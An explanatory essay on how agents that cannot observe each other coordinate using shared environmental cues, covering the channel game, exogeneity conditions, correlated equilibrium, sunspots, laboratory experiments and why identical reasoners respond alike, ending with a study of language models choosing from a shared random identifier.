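# Shared environmental cues as coordination signals between agents that cannot read each other's actions

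## Coordinating without seeing the other agent, and what counts as an environmental cue

Agents that cannot see or message each other can still coordinate if each bases its action on something they all observe. Two friends who have lost touch in a city might both go to the station when it rains and to the park when it is dry. Two radios that share a frequency might take turns by the clock. The rain and the clock are environmental cues, meaning features of the world that the agents can observe, that none of them controls, and that are not agents' actions. An agent's rule maps each value of a cue to an action. Game theorists, computer scientists, biologists and economists have all studied such arrangements, usually under other names, and they do not quite agree on what counts as a cue.

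### Matching and anti-matching games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A player with a pure strategy chooses a single action, while a player with a mixed strategy picks among its actions at random, with fixed probabilities, using private randomness (random choices independent of everyone else's). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could expect to do better by changing only its own strategy.

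In a matching game, agents do well by choosing the same action. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) uses about the smallest one possible. Two agents, A and B, each move left or right, and both get 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. Both going left is an equilibrium, and so is both going right. In a third equilibrium, each agent tosses a fair coin. If B goes left half the time, A will meet B half the time whatever A does, so A has no reason to change. Each agent gets 1/2 on average by tossing coins, compared with 1 when both choose the same side. Both agents can work all of this out and still not know which way to go, because the payoffs don't favour either side.

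In an anti-matching game the agents do well by choosing different actions. A driver prefers the road that fewer others take, and a bidder prefers the auction with fewer rivals. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, give both examples, but their main interest is radio, where two devices that transmit on one channel at the same moment both fail. The two-agent version is the channel game. Each agent either transmits or stays quiet. An agent that transmits alone gets 1, a quiet agent gets 0, and if both transmit, each of them pays a cost c, which is greater than zero (think of the wasted battery power). With A's payoff first in each cell:

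| | B stays quiet | B transmits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays quiet | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A transmits | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

It is an equilibrium for A to transmit and B to stay quiet, because A would lose 1 by stopping and B would go from 0 to −c by transmitting too. The same holds with the roles swapped. Both staying quiet is not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by transmitting, nor is both transmitting, since either would gain by stopping.

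That leaves mixed strategies. If B transmits with probability p, then A gets 0 by staying quiet, and by transmitting A expects

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−c) = 1 − p(1 + c).

A is willing to randomise only if the two options are worth the same to it, so 1 − p(1 + c) must equal 0, which gives p = 1/(1 + c). By symmetry A must transmit with the same probability. Each agent then expects exactly 0, as if it had never had a radio. (Cigler and Faltings attach the probability 1/(c + 1) to staying quiet, which looks like a slip. The two versions coincide when c is 1. When c is 3, an opponent that stayed quiet a quarter of the time would transmit three quarters of the time, A would expect −2 from transmitting, and A would never transmit at all.)

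With c = 3, each agent transmits a quarter of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Exactly one of them transmits in 3/8 of rounds, which gains the pair an average of 3/8 per round. They collide in 1/16 of rounds and jointly lose 6 each time, which cancels that gain. The channel is idle in the remaining 9/16. Each agent therefore averages a payoff of zero. A pure equilibrium avoids both collisions and idle rounds, but one agent gets the whole payoff. It also requires the agents to know which of them is A, and two devices running the same program have no obvious way to know that. Reasoning alike would help them in the left-right game, but here it makes them collide.

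Real networks face this problem with many agents at once. In ALOHA, an early protocol in which devices transmit without a schedule, at most about 37 per cent of transmissions get through, a figure Cigler and Faltings cite. Devices that negotiate a schedule come close to 100 per cent, but the messages they send to negotiate it use up part of the capacity it saves.

### Why the other agent's action may be no use as evidence

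Either game would be easy for an agent that could watch the other agent move first. Often it cannot, for several reasons.

Agents that move simultaneously cannot see each other's actions before choosing their own. Agents that move at different times are in the same position if they cannot observe each other. The usual formal model for teams of machines, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), describes a world whose state changes with the combined actions of several agents, each of which receives only its own observations. In the standard version, agents know their own actions but do not observe each other's (*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, 2011). *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots on a grid that have to meet as soon as possible. Each robot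 knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and sometimes stays in place when it tries to move.

Even agents that can see the results of a round may not see the actions that produced them. Boutilier studies this problem. In his noisy version of the left-right game, each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to the opposite side. Two agents that both try to go left end up together 82 per cent of the time. Suppose A tries left, lands left, and finds B on the right. B probably tried to go right, but if A started with even odds on B's choice, A should still assign a probability of 0.1 to B having tried left and slipped.

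Even a small uncertainty of this sort can seriously disrupt coordination between agents that learn from experience. Suppose two agents each keep a running count of what the other seems to do, go to the side the count favours, and toss a coin when it is level. If they can see each other's actions and mismatch in the first round, each switches sides, they mismatch again, and their counts are level. They then toss coins again and have an even chance of meeting, so the probability that they have still not coordinated halves every two rounds. When they see only noisy outcomes, the counts no longer return to level. After one mismatch, A's count for B is 1.1 for left and 1.9 for right, and B's count for A is the reverse. After the next mismatch, the counts are about 1.94 and 2.06. They come close to level but never reach it, so neither agent tosses a coin again, and the two keep mismatching as long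 as every action has its likely result. Only an unlikely result can break the cycle, and in Boutilier's simulations agents with more reliable actions accordingly took longer to coordinate.

Agents can get even less feedback in the larger version of the channel game that Cigler and Faltings study, which has many agents and several channels. A transmitting agent learns only whether its own transmission got through. With two agents on one channel, an agent can infer from a collision that the other also transmitted, though too late to avoid it, but with twenty agents it can't tell which of the others caused the collision.

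The remaining reason has more to do with reasoning than with eyesight. An agent that cannot observe the other's action may try to predict it, but the other's action depends on a prediction too. The economist Thomas Schelling posed the problem of a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreed meeting place. In the version worked through in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Robert should search the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will. Liz will go there only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs expectations about her expectations, then expectations about her expectations about his, and there is no point at which the series has to stop. Prediction here does not uncover a fact that was already settled, since each move waits on the other. (If the two had conflicting aims there would be a further hazard,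 because an agent that adjusts to its rival's commitments gives the rival a reason to commit first.)

Schelling observed that the couple will probably find each other anyway, by thinking of a place obvious to both. Common knowledge of where they are going would settle the matter completely. A fact is common knowledge among a group of agents if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. If every student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late, each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud in front of the others, it becomes common knowledge.

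The difference has practical effects, as an old puzzle shows. Two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not his own, so each knows that at least one face is messy. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each diner then reasons that if his own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped his face at the first ring. Both conclude that their own faces are messy, and they wipe them at the second ring. Neither could have reached this conclusion without the announcement, even though both already knew what the cook announced.

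An event that everyone can see can serve the same purpose as the cook's announcement, which is a large part of why cues are useful. Boutilier reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. He wants his agents to settle on a convention, a fixed way of acting that they no longer reconsider. He warns that agents who use personal information to decide when to settle may settle on different conventions and stay there, so he has them use only information that all of them can see. If both agents land on the left, the most likely explanation among the good joint actions is that both went left. Each can work this out without consulting its own memory, and each knows that the other can. From then on they go left, even if both had tried to go right and slipped.

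The place where the two agents landed is a public signal there, but it also resulted from their own actions. A definition of an environmental cue must specify whether such cases count.

### The condition that a cue's value does not depend on what the agents do

Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish three ways in which agents in a Dec-POMDP can share information. In direct communication, one agent sends another a message, such as an instruction to bring a tool to a given spot. In indirect communication, one agent's action changes what another observes. For example, two robots might agree to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another place otherwise. The third way uses what they call common uncontrollable features, and their example is the weather. Both robots can tell whether the sun is shining, and neither can change it. If they have agreed beforehand to meet at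 one place in sunshine and at another otherwise, they can coordinate without exchanging messages.

An environmental cue is a common uncontrollable feature in roughly this sense. For Goldman and Zilberstein a feature is common if it belongs to the part of the world that each agent observes, and it is uncontrollable if its probabilities, given the state of the world, are the same whichever action an agent takes. Write x for the current value of the cue, x′ for its next value, s for the whole current state, and a₁ and a₂ for the two agents' actions. The condition is then

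P(x′ | s, a₁, a₂) = P(x′ | s).

Their own formula is slightly weaker because it varies one agent's action at a time and leaves out the other's, which can mislead. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and agents A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to flip theirs. Whichever action one agent takes, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, but the two actions together determine its state. The condition should therefore hold for the joint action, as written above.

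The test also misses delayed effects. Suppose both agents can read a river gauge, and one of them can open a sluice some way upstream. Opening the sluice today fills the stretch of river above the gauge, which raises the reading the day after tomorrow but doesn't affect tomorrow's. The state s includes the water already upstream, and given that state, today's action makes no difference to the next reading, so the gauge passes the test every day. Yet the agent at the sluice can set the gauge to whatever level it likes, with a day's delay.

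Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter condition that closes the gap. They split the state into a part x and a remainder e that actions may change, and call x exogenous only if its next value depends on nothing except its present one. For two agents this becomes

P(x′ | x, e, a₁, a₂) = P(x′ | x).

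The gauge now fails, because its next reading depends on the water upstream, which belongs to e. This definition was meant for removing variation in a single agent's reward that the agent can't control, since that variation makes it hard for the agent to learn what its own actions achieve. Although that purpose is quite different from coordination, the definition is still the better standard for a cue, with perhaps one relaxation. Tomorrow's weather may depend on all of last week, not only on today, and *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) allows for this by letting each new value depend on the variable's entire past but not on the agent's action.

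Checking whether a model meets the condition can take some care. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines exogenous events as those that change the state much as actions do but are beyond the decision maker's control, and notes that modellers may include the effects of such events in the probabilities they assign to actions. For example, a table of what happens when a robot drives north may include the chance that rain starts on the way. Rain meets the condition if that chance is the same in the table for every other action. The simulation in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) models time of day and weather separately from the agent's actions. Each has a single transition table, and in the one for time of day, afternoon always follows morning. A variable that the agent can influence has two tables, one for each action.

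Goldman and Zilberstein name this way of sharing information but exclude it from the rest of their analysis. They assume that every change in the system results from the agents' actions, but they allow features that are fixed or change deterministically, such as time. They describe problems with uncontrollable features as open, because such features make the agents' observations depend on each other in ways that their classification does not cover.

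### Clocks, traffic lights, trails and prices

A clock meets the independence condition, and its perfect predictability does not disqualify it. But two agents usually read separate clocks, and if those clocks drift apart, the agents get different readings at the same moment and no longer share an observation. Weather also meets the condition, since robots don't affect it, but it may rain on one robot and not on the other.

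A traffic light on a fixed timer passes the test too. A light triggered by a road sensor or a pedestrian button does not, at least for the people who trigger it. Unlike the weather, a traffic light shows red to one street and green to the other. This makes it a role cue, which shows agents different values and so can assign them different actions. A public cue shows every agent the same value, so it carries no information about which agent is which. Either kind fails if an agent misses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pedestrian who holds up traffic by crossing against a red light that all the motorists noticed and she did not. The light was working properly, but she and the drivers lacked common knowledge of its colour.

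An ant pheromone trail fails the condition because the ants are still changing it. Ants lay the trail as they walk, and its strength reflects how many have passed, so an ant that follows it is responding to the earlier actions of other ants. In Goldman and Zilberstein's terms, this is indirect communication, and the trail itself can be called a trace. Something that agents made can still meet the condition if they no longer change it. An old stone path, for example, was made by earlier walkers, but it no longer changes as people use it, so present walkers can treat it as they would a river or a hill.

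Glowing bacteria are a harder case. They secrete certain molecules, and when the population is dense enough for the density of these molecules to reach a threshold, they all light up together. Biologists call this quorum sensing. A recent conference abstract, *The evolution of joint action*, counts the molecules' density as a correlation device, which it defines as a circumstance external to the interaction on which the participants condition their actions, knowingly or not. The argument is that each bacterium affects the density but none controls it. That is true, but the argument doesn't separate the individual bacterium from the colony, as the formal condition does. The density is effectively given for one bacterium among millions, but it is a product of what the colony's members do, so under the strict condition it is a trace.

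Many real quantities have this mixed character. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) calls a state controllable if decisions affect it directly or indirectly, and notes that some states, such as the water in a reservoir, evolve through a mixture of outside and controllable processes. Road congestion is another example, because both snow and the drivers themselves slow the traffic. One car adds almost nothing, as with the bacteria, but treating congestion as given has worse consequences, because congestion is what the drivers are trying to avoid producing. The forecast of snow would be a sound cue for these drivers, but the traffic report is not, because if everyone who hears that the north road is clear takes it, the road will not stay clear.

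Whether a feature of the environment, such as a price, counts as a cue depends on which agents are using it and what actions they can take. Cigler and Faltings suggest the decimal part of a stock price as a signal for radios sharing a channel, along with a common clock or a broadcast on a set frequency. Radios do not trade shares, so they cannot affect the price. Traders in that stock partly determine those digits, and a trader with enough money could nudge them. Dietterich and colleagues give a similar example, in which the number and behaviour of a mobile phone network's customers are exogenous to the operator but not to the customers themselves.

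In mixed cases, it helps to measure how far a feature falls short of being a perfect cue. Dietterich and colleagues use such a measure in their algorithms, which search data for exogenous variables. They estimate a conditional mutual information, which is how much the agent's action and the controllable part of the state add to a prediction of a variable's next value once its present value is known. This is zero for a perfect cue. In practice they accept anything below a small threshold, and the same tolerance seems reasonable when the cue is density for a bacterium or price for a small investor.

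Agents can also coordinate on signals that they affect. Cigler and Faltings report that a group of engineers implemented their method in a real wireless network, using the data that the devices were already transmitting as the shared signal. Throughput rose to two or three times that of random-access protocols like ALOHA, even though the devices' own actions produced the signal. A signal that the agents don't affect is safer, though. If one agent in the channel game could set the signal, it would choose the value at which it transmits and the other stays quiet. And when the signal shifts in response to how agents act on it, as on the north road, an agent has to forecast that shift before it can use the reading.

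Messages differ from cues even more. A sender chooses what to transmit, so a message can convey the sender's intentions or private observations, which a cue such as sunshine cannot. Messages also use bandwidth and may inform competitors, problems that cues mostly avoid. Current theory often groups all of these together. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026), for example, defines common information as whatever part of their joint history of observations and actions the agents share. This definition is useful for planning, but too broad to distinguish environmental cues such as the weather from other shared information.

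### What an agent can learn from a cue

A feature that every agent can see and none can influence may still be useless for coordination. A cue helps A predict B only if it is informative, meaning that it changes the probabilities A should assign to B's actions.

Some cues help agents coordinate by affecting payoffs. If one of two meeting places floods when it rains, rain gives A good reason to think B will go to the other, even without a prior agreement. Many independent variables affect payoffs in this way. In the 2022 simulation with the separate weather table, the agent's reward can depend on how much a person walks, which is influenced by weather the agent cannot control.

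Whether the minute is odd or even has no such bearing on the channel game, because the payoff table is the same in every minute. A can learn about B's action from such a cue only if B conditions on it, or on something that varies with it. Suppose c is 3 and B ignores the clock, transmitting a quarter of the time. Then A expects 0 from transmitting in either kind of minute, so the clock doesn't help it. If B instead transmits in every even minute and stays quiet in odd ones, A can tell from the clock when to transmit. Cigler and Faltings call this type of signal "stupid" because it has nothing to do with the game, and the agents give it meaning by acting differently on its different values.

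While neither A nor B looks at the clock, neither gains by starting to, so ignoring a cue can be as stable as using it. Goldman and Zilberstein's robots avoid this problem because they made their plan together before setting out. But robots in that position could also have agreed to meet at the first location whatever the weather, and they would have done just as well unless the weather affects the journey or the meeting places. Agents that have had no chance to agree can't plan this way. The two radios would have trouble even if they could talk beforehand, because each would want the agreement in which it transmits and the other stays quiet.

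## What a shared cue makes possible

Suppose the two radios in the channel game can both see a fair coin before each round. On heads A transmits and B stays quiet, and on tails they swap. They never collide or leave the channel idle, so each gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/2. Without the coin, each would average 0 in the mixed equilibrium, and in a pure equilibrium one would get 1 and the other 0. Cigler and Faltings point out that the game's Nash equilibria are either efficient or fair but never both, whereas the outcome with the coin is both.

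The coin is useful only if the agents follow it. When it shows heads, A expects B to stay quiet, so A gets 1 by transmitting and 0 by staying quiet. When it shows tails, A expects B to transmit, so A gets 0 by staying quiet and −c by transmitting. A therefore does best to follow the coin, and so does B. If A ignored the coin and transmitted in every round, it would average (1 − c)/2, which is less than the 1/2 it averages by following the coin, however small the collision penalty c is.

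### Correlated equilibrium

The coin arrangement is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a simpler version of the definition. Chance draws a combination of actions, one for each agent, with probabilities that all the agents know. Each agent then receives a signal that names its own action but not the others'. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by departing from its own signal while the others follow theirs. With two agents, this means that for every action a that an agent's signal might name, and every alternative b,

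Σₖ p(a, k) · [u(a, k) − u(b, k)] ≥ 0.

Here p(a, k) is the probability that this agent's signal names a and the other's names k, and u is this agent's payoff. The sum is taken over the other agent's possible actions and is this agent's average loss from doing b whenever its signal names a. In the channel game each signal reveals the other agent's signal, so each sum has only one nonzero term. That term is ½ · (1 − 0) when A's signal is to transmit and ½ · (0 + c) when A's signal is to stay quiet, and both are positive.

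If the signals are independent, an agent learns nothing about the others from its own, and the definition reduces to that of a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, which makes correlated equilibria easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

A shared coin can't sustain every pattern of behavior the agents might like. Aumann's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a coin decided which of them defects, each would average 3, more than they get by both cooperating. But the player assigned to cooperate gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, so the plan fails.

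Like the pure equilibria, the coin solution to the channel game assumes that each agent already knows whether it is A or B. A radio that doesn't know its own letter can't follow the rule "on heads, A transmits." This assumption is easy to overlook because game theorists usually number the players before the analysis starts. The payoff of 1/2 each therefore comes from the coin and a prior assignment of roles together.

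### Public cues and private signals

Even when agents know their roles, a public cue can only select which Nash equilibrium they play at each of its values. Suppose that every agent sees the same value and receives no other signal. Any randomness left in their actions is then private, so their actions are independent given that value. If no agent gains by deviating at that value, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. The agents' expected payoffs are therefore an average of Nash equilibrium payoffs, weighted by how often each value comes up.

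In the channel game this limit costs nothing, because the agents can never get more than 1 between them and the coin already gives them that. It does matter in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Aumann uses these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

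In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with a probability q that leaves the other indifferent between swerving and going straight. Swerving is worth 6(1 − q) + 2q and going straight is worth 7(1 − q). These are equal when q is 1/3, and each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3, or about 4.67.

A fair coin that decides who goes straight gives each driver an expected payoff of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, slightly less than the 14/3 each gets by randomising separately. The coin prevents crashes, but it also prevents both drivers from swerving, the outcome with the highest total payoff. No other public cue can give both drivers more than 14/3, because it can only average the three equilibria, and the drivers' joint payoff is 9 in each pure equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one.

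Drivers can do better with private signals. Suppose chance picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and each driver learns only its own action. A driver told to go straight knows the other was told to swerve, so it gets 7 by complying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers do best to comply, and each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

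This works only because each driver knows just part of the outcome. If the drivers knew that both had received the signal to swerve, each would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. The temptation to go straight also limits how often the device can send both drivers that signal. It can do so half the time and pick each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, which raises the average to 5.25 each. A driver who gets the signal to swerve is then indifferent between swerving and going straight. If the device sent both drivers that signal any more often, the driver would go straight, so the drivers can't reach an average of 6 each.

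A feature of the environment can supply signals like these if the agents have different views of it. Suppose the wind is equally likely to come from the north, the east or the south, and that A can tell only whether it is a north wind and B only whether it is a south wind. If A goes straight in a north wind, B goes straight in a south wind, and each swerves otherwise, they get the same 5 each. (Aumann's 1974 paper has a device of this kind with three abstract signals.) Agents can therefore do better with a worse view of the world, which would be impossible for an agent deciding alone.

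### Teams that share one payoff

So far the agents have had partly conflicting interests. A team with a single common payoff is a different case. If its members can agree on any joint plan in advance, a cue with no bearing on the payoff can't improve on the best plan. Suppose they follow one plan on heads, worth 8, and another on tails, worth 6. They average 7, and would do better to follow the first plan whatever the coin shows. In general, if the cue takes the value x with probability p(x) and the plan that the team follows at x is worth V(x), then

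Σₓ p(x) · V(x) ≤ maxₓ V(x),

because an average can't exceed its largest term. The argument also covers correlated private signals, since each combination of signals picks out a joint plan too. It doesn't apply to a cue that carries information about payoffs, such as rain when one of the meeting places floods, because the best plan may then depend on the cue's value.

The argument assumes that the team can carry out the best plan, but a team with limited memory may not be able to. Suppose two robots must lift crates together. Crates arrive alternately at a left dock and a right dock, each only after the robots have lifted the previous one. The robots can't see the docks and remember nothing from earlier rounds. If both always go left, they lift at most one crate. If each tosses its own coin, they are both at the correct dock in a quarter of rounds. If they use one coin that both can see,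 they always go to the same dock and lift a crate in half of all rounds. With a shared clock, they can go left in even minutes and right in odd ones, and lift a crate in every round after at most one miss.

The cue is useful to the robots as a substitute for memory. If they could remember which way they went last time, they could alternate without a clock. For any run of coin tosses, there is a fixed sequence of moves that works just as well, but the robots would need memory to follow it.

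Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2007), in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, tested this on teams of simulated agents. Each agent had a small, fixed number of memory states. Its current state determined the probabilities of its actions, and its action and the observation that followed determined the probabilities of its next state. Some teams also had a correlation device, a shared random signal that took one of two values and changed independently of the task.

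The device helped much more in some tasks than in others. In one task, two robots collect cans and need each other's help with the large ones. The device helped when the robots had few memory states, but stopped helping as they got more. In another task, two agents choose between a door with treasure behind it and a door with a tiger behind it, and do better if they make the same choice. The device improved results considerably in this task.

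The device made no difference to the best results in a broadcasting task much like the channel game, but with one payoff for the whole team. With or without the device, the team scored 9.1, however many memory states it had. The first agent nearly always has a message to send, and the second rarely does. If the first always transmits and the second never does, the score also works out at 9.1, so the device can add little.

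With an older method for finding plans, the device raised the score on the same task from 4.7 to 6.3 for agents with one memory state, but lowered it from 8.6 to 7.8 for agents with three. A team can always ignore the device, so the drop must come from the method, which stops at plans that no small change would improve. The device also slowed the search, by a factor of about 2.5 for agents with four memory states under the newer method.

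### Sunspots

Economists call a random cue that has no bearing on payoffs a sunspot. Cass and Shell brought the idea to wide attention in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983). Many economists at the time held that fundamentals determine how an economy uses its resources, so private investment will be stable if the environment is. Cass and Shell asked whether a self-fulfilling prophecy could have real effects in such an economy, even if everyone's expectations were rational. The term was partly a joke. According to INET's *They Called It a Sunspot*, Shell borrowed it from Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought that sunspots drove the business cycle by affecting the climate and crops. Shell's usage differs from Jevons's because the sunspots Jevons described would affect payoffs.

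*Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) reports an experiment on self-fulfilling prophecy in which people played firms in a model economy. Each firm is more productive when other firms employ more people, so it is profitable to expand when others expand and to cut back when others cut back. The economy can settle at high or low employment, and firms make more profit at the high level. If every firm expects the others to expand after one announcement and cut back after another, each does best to do the same, and employment follows the announcements even though they contain no news. In some sessions, the players coordinated on the announcements. In others, they seemed to settle at the high or low level and stay there.

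The difference between public cues and private signals also matters here. *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987) analyses a simple economy that lasts for a limited time, and concludes that irrelevant randomness can affect it if and only if people observe the randomness differently. The paper counts randomness as having an effect only if it produces prices and allocations that could not occur in any equilibrium without randomness. By that standard, an announcement that everyone hears has no effect if it only moves the economy from one such equilibrium to another. The standard is rather strict, since people can lose their jobs in such a move.

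### Laboratory tests

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, ran the most informative test of whether people use private recommendations in this way, with 192 people in 16 sessions. Their subjects played a version of Chicken in which both players get 7 if they both swerve and 0 if they both go straight. If only one goes straight, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. Each subject played 40 rounds against changing opponents, and in 20 of those rounds a computer privately recommended an action to each player. The experimenters read out the probabilities behind the recommendations in advance and made clear that nobody had to follow them.

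They compared four sets of probabilities. The "good" recommendations were Aumann's, which gave the three outcomes without a crash equal chances. The "Nash" recommendations worked like a fair coin that decides who goes straight. The "bad" ones told both players to go straight 20 per cent of the time and only one of them the rest of the time, which is a poor correlated equilibrium but still an equilibrium. The "very good" ones told both to swerve 80 per cent of the time. Following these would give higher payoffs than following any of the others, but they aren't an equilibrium, because a player told to swerve can be fairly sure that the other will swerve too, and does better by going straight.

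| Recommendations | Average payoff if both always comply | Average payoff earned | Recommendations followed | Expected under mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 5.44 | 73% | 53% |
| Nash | 6.00 | 5.65 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 4.80 | 5.18 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 6.80 | 5.35 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often subjects would have complied by chance if they had ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium. Subjects clearly responded to the good and Nash recommendations, and those who complied more often tended to earn more. Subjects largely ignored the very good recommendations, so they weren't simply obeying the experimenters or being drawn in by a high payoff that wouldn't last. The bad recommendations had a weak effect, even though complying with them was optimal for anyone who expected the other player to comply. Subjects did better by mostly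 ignoring them than they would have by always complying.

The results fit the theory's finer predictions less well. In rounds without recommendations, subjects had an average payoff of 5.39, close to the 5.4 of the mixed equilibrium, and the good recommendations barely improved on that. Aumann's scheme should have produced higher payoffs than the coin-like one, but it produced slightly lower ones. Duffy and Feltovich found no statistically significant differences in payoffs between the four treatments, so the order may be due to chance. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people can gain the extra payoff that private signals make possible in theory.

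Experiments on sunspots use cues that don't name an action. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) made irrelevant announcements to people trading in a market, and report the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. The equilibria arose only when traders shared an understanding of what the announcement meant, so its wording mattered even though its content was irrelevant. They always appeared in a call market, where traders submit bids and offers that the others can't see and all trades happen at one price. They appeared only occasionally in a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers come in. A plausible reason is that traders who can see what the others are doing have less need of an outside cue.

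Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019), in *The power of sunspots*, varied who saw which signal in a coordination game with several equilibria. One equilibrium was risk-dominant, which roughly means that it was the safest choice for a player unsure of what the others would do. In the 2011 version of the study, they describe varying both the number of signals and the likelihood that different subjects received the same one. When everyone saw a single prominent signal, subjects readily learned to follow it. When each subject also had a private signal, the public one had less influence. Signals moved subjects further from the safe choice when they agreed more closely and were easier to combine.

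Fehr and colleagues also found that private signals could drive behaviour when they agreed often enough, even where following them is not an equilibrium. In theory, near agreement may not be enough. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 and lose the square of the distance between their choices. Each sees a private signal, high or low with equal chances, and the two signals agree 90 per cent of the time. If B chooses 100 on high and 0 on low, A's best choice is the average of what B might choose, which is 90 on high and 10 on low. If B foresees this, B's best choice on high is 82, and repeating the reasoning takes both players to 50, whatever their signals. Real players seem to stop well before 50. Imperfectly shared cues are therefore more useful in practice than in theory, at least with people, who may not carry the reasoning as far as a machine would.

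### How agents come to share a rule

A correlated equilibrium describes agents that already share a rule, but not how they came to share it. Aumann gave a reason to expect such equilibria even without an actual coin or mediator. He proved that agents' actions form one if every agent maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, and this is common knowledge. But the proof assumes that the agents start from the same probabilities for everything, including what each of them will do in each state of the world. Without that assumption, very little follows. In Aumann's example, one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet each expects to win 3 on average because each believes it will win 9 two times in three and lose 9 otherwise. Duffy and Feltovich cite the economist Faruk Gul's objection that a theory should explain where such shared beliefs come from.

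In their own experiment the shared beliefs came from the experimenters, who announced the probabilities aloud and sent signals that named actions. Even then, subjects could not be sure that their opponents would comply. Cason and Sharma examined that doubt in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, using a game of the same type as Chicken. People were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations when they played other people, but they reached the intended equilibrium when they played robots that always complied. They also reached it when another person received the robot's earnings, so their reluctance had little to do with who got the money and came from uncertainty about what the other player would do.

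A coin or a change in the weather doesn't specify an action, so it gives agents even less guidance. In the channel game, a rule that has A transmit on heads and B on tails is exactly as good as the reverse. If A follows the first rule and B follows the reverse, both transmit on heads and neither does on tails. Each then averages −c/2, worse than the 0 they would have got without the coin.

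## Why identical reasoners respond to the same cue in the same way

Two radios that run the same program can't have opposite rules for the coin, because both follow the rule the program produces. If that rule is to transmit on heads, both transmit on heads and collide. The coin helped A and B only because they responded to it differently, and agents that reason identically need some reason to respond differently.

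### The argument

The argument that such agents will act alike has three premises:

1. The agents use the same procedure to choose.
2. They receive the same input, including whatever each knows about its own position.
3. Neither has any randomness that is independent of the other's.

Without randomness, a procedure gives one output for each input, so two agents with the same procedure and the same input produce the same output. A public cue doesn't change this, because it gives both agents the same extra input. The cue can affect which action they take, but they both take the same one. In the left-right game, taking the same action is enough, so they meet every time. In the channel game, they either both stay quiet and get 0 or both transmit and lose c, whatever the coin shows.

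*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) defines two players as homogeneous if they produce the same output whenever they receive the same input and the same string of random bits. Homogeneous players can therefore act differently only if their inputs or their random bits differ.

### Near-copies and agents that believe they are alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called reasoning that relies on this argument superrationality. A superrational player in a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the other player will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players do better if they cooperate. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes him calling this assumption a statement of faith that reasoning is universal among rational thinkers. The assumption is better justified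 for two copies of a program than for two people.

Suppose two agents are near-copies that give the same output on a fraction r of the inputs they meet. In a two-action matching game they succeed with probability r, and in an anti-matching game with probability 1 − r. If r is 0.9, they match almost as well as exact copies but differ only one time in ten, so small differences in design do little to help them choose different actions.

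Agents from different makers can also behave alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked language models to decide whether to participate in an activity so that the share of participants would be close to a target. Each prompt included a long random identifier that was irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it was low enough. In an exploratory comparison, these models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with the 53 per cent expected from independent choices.

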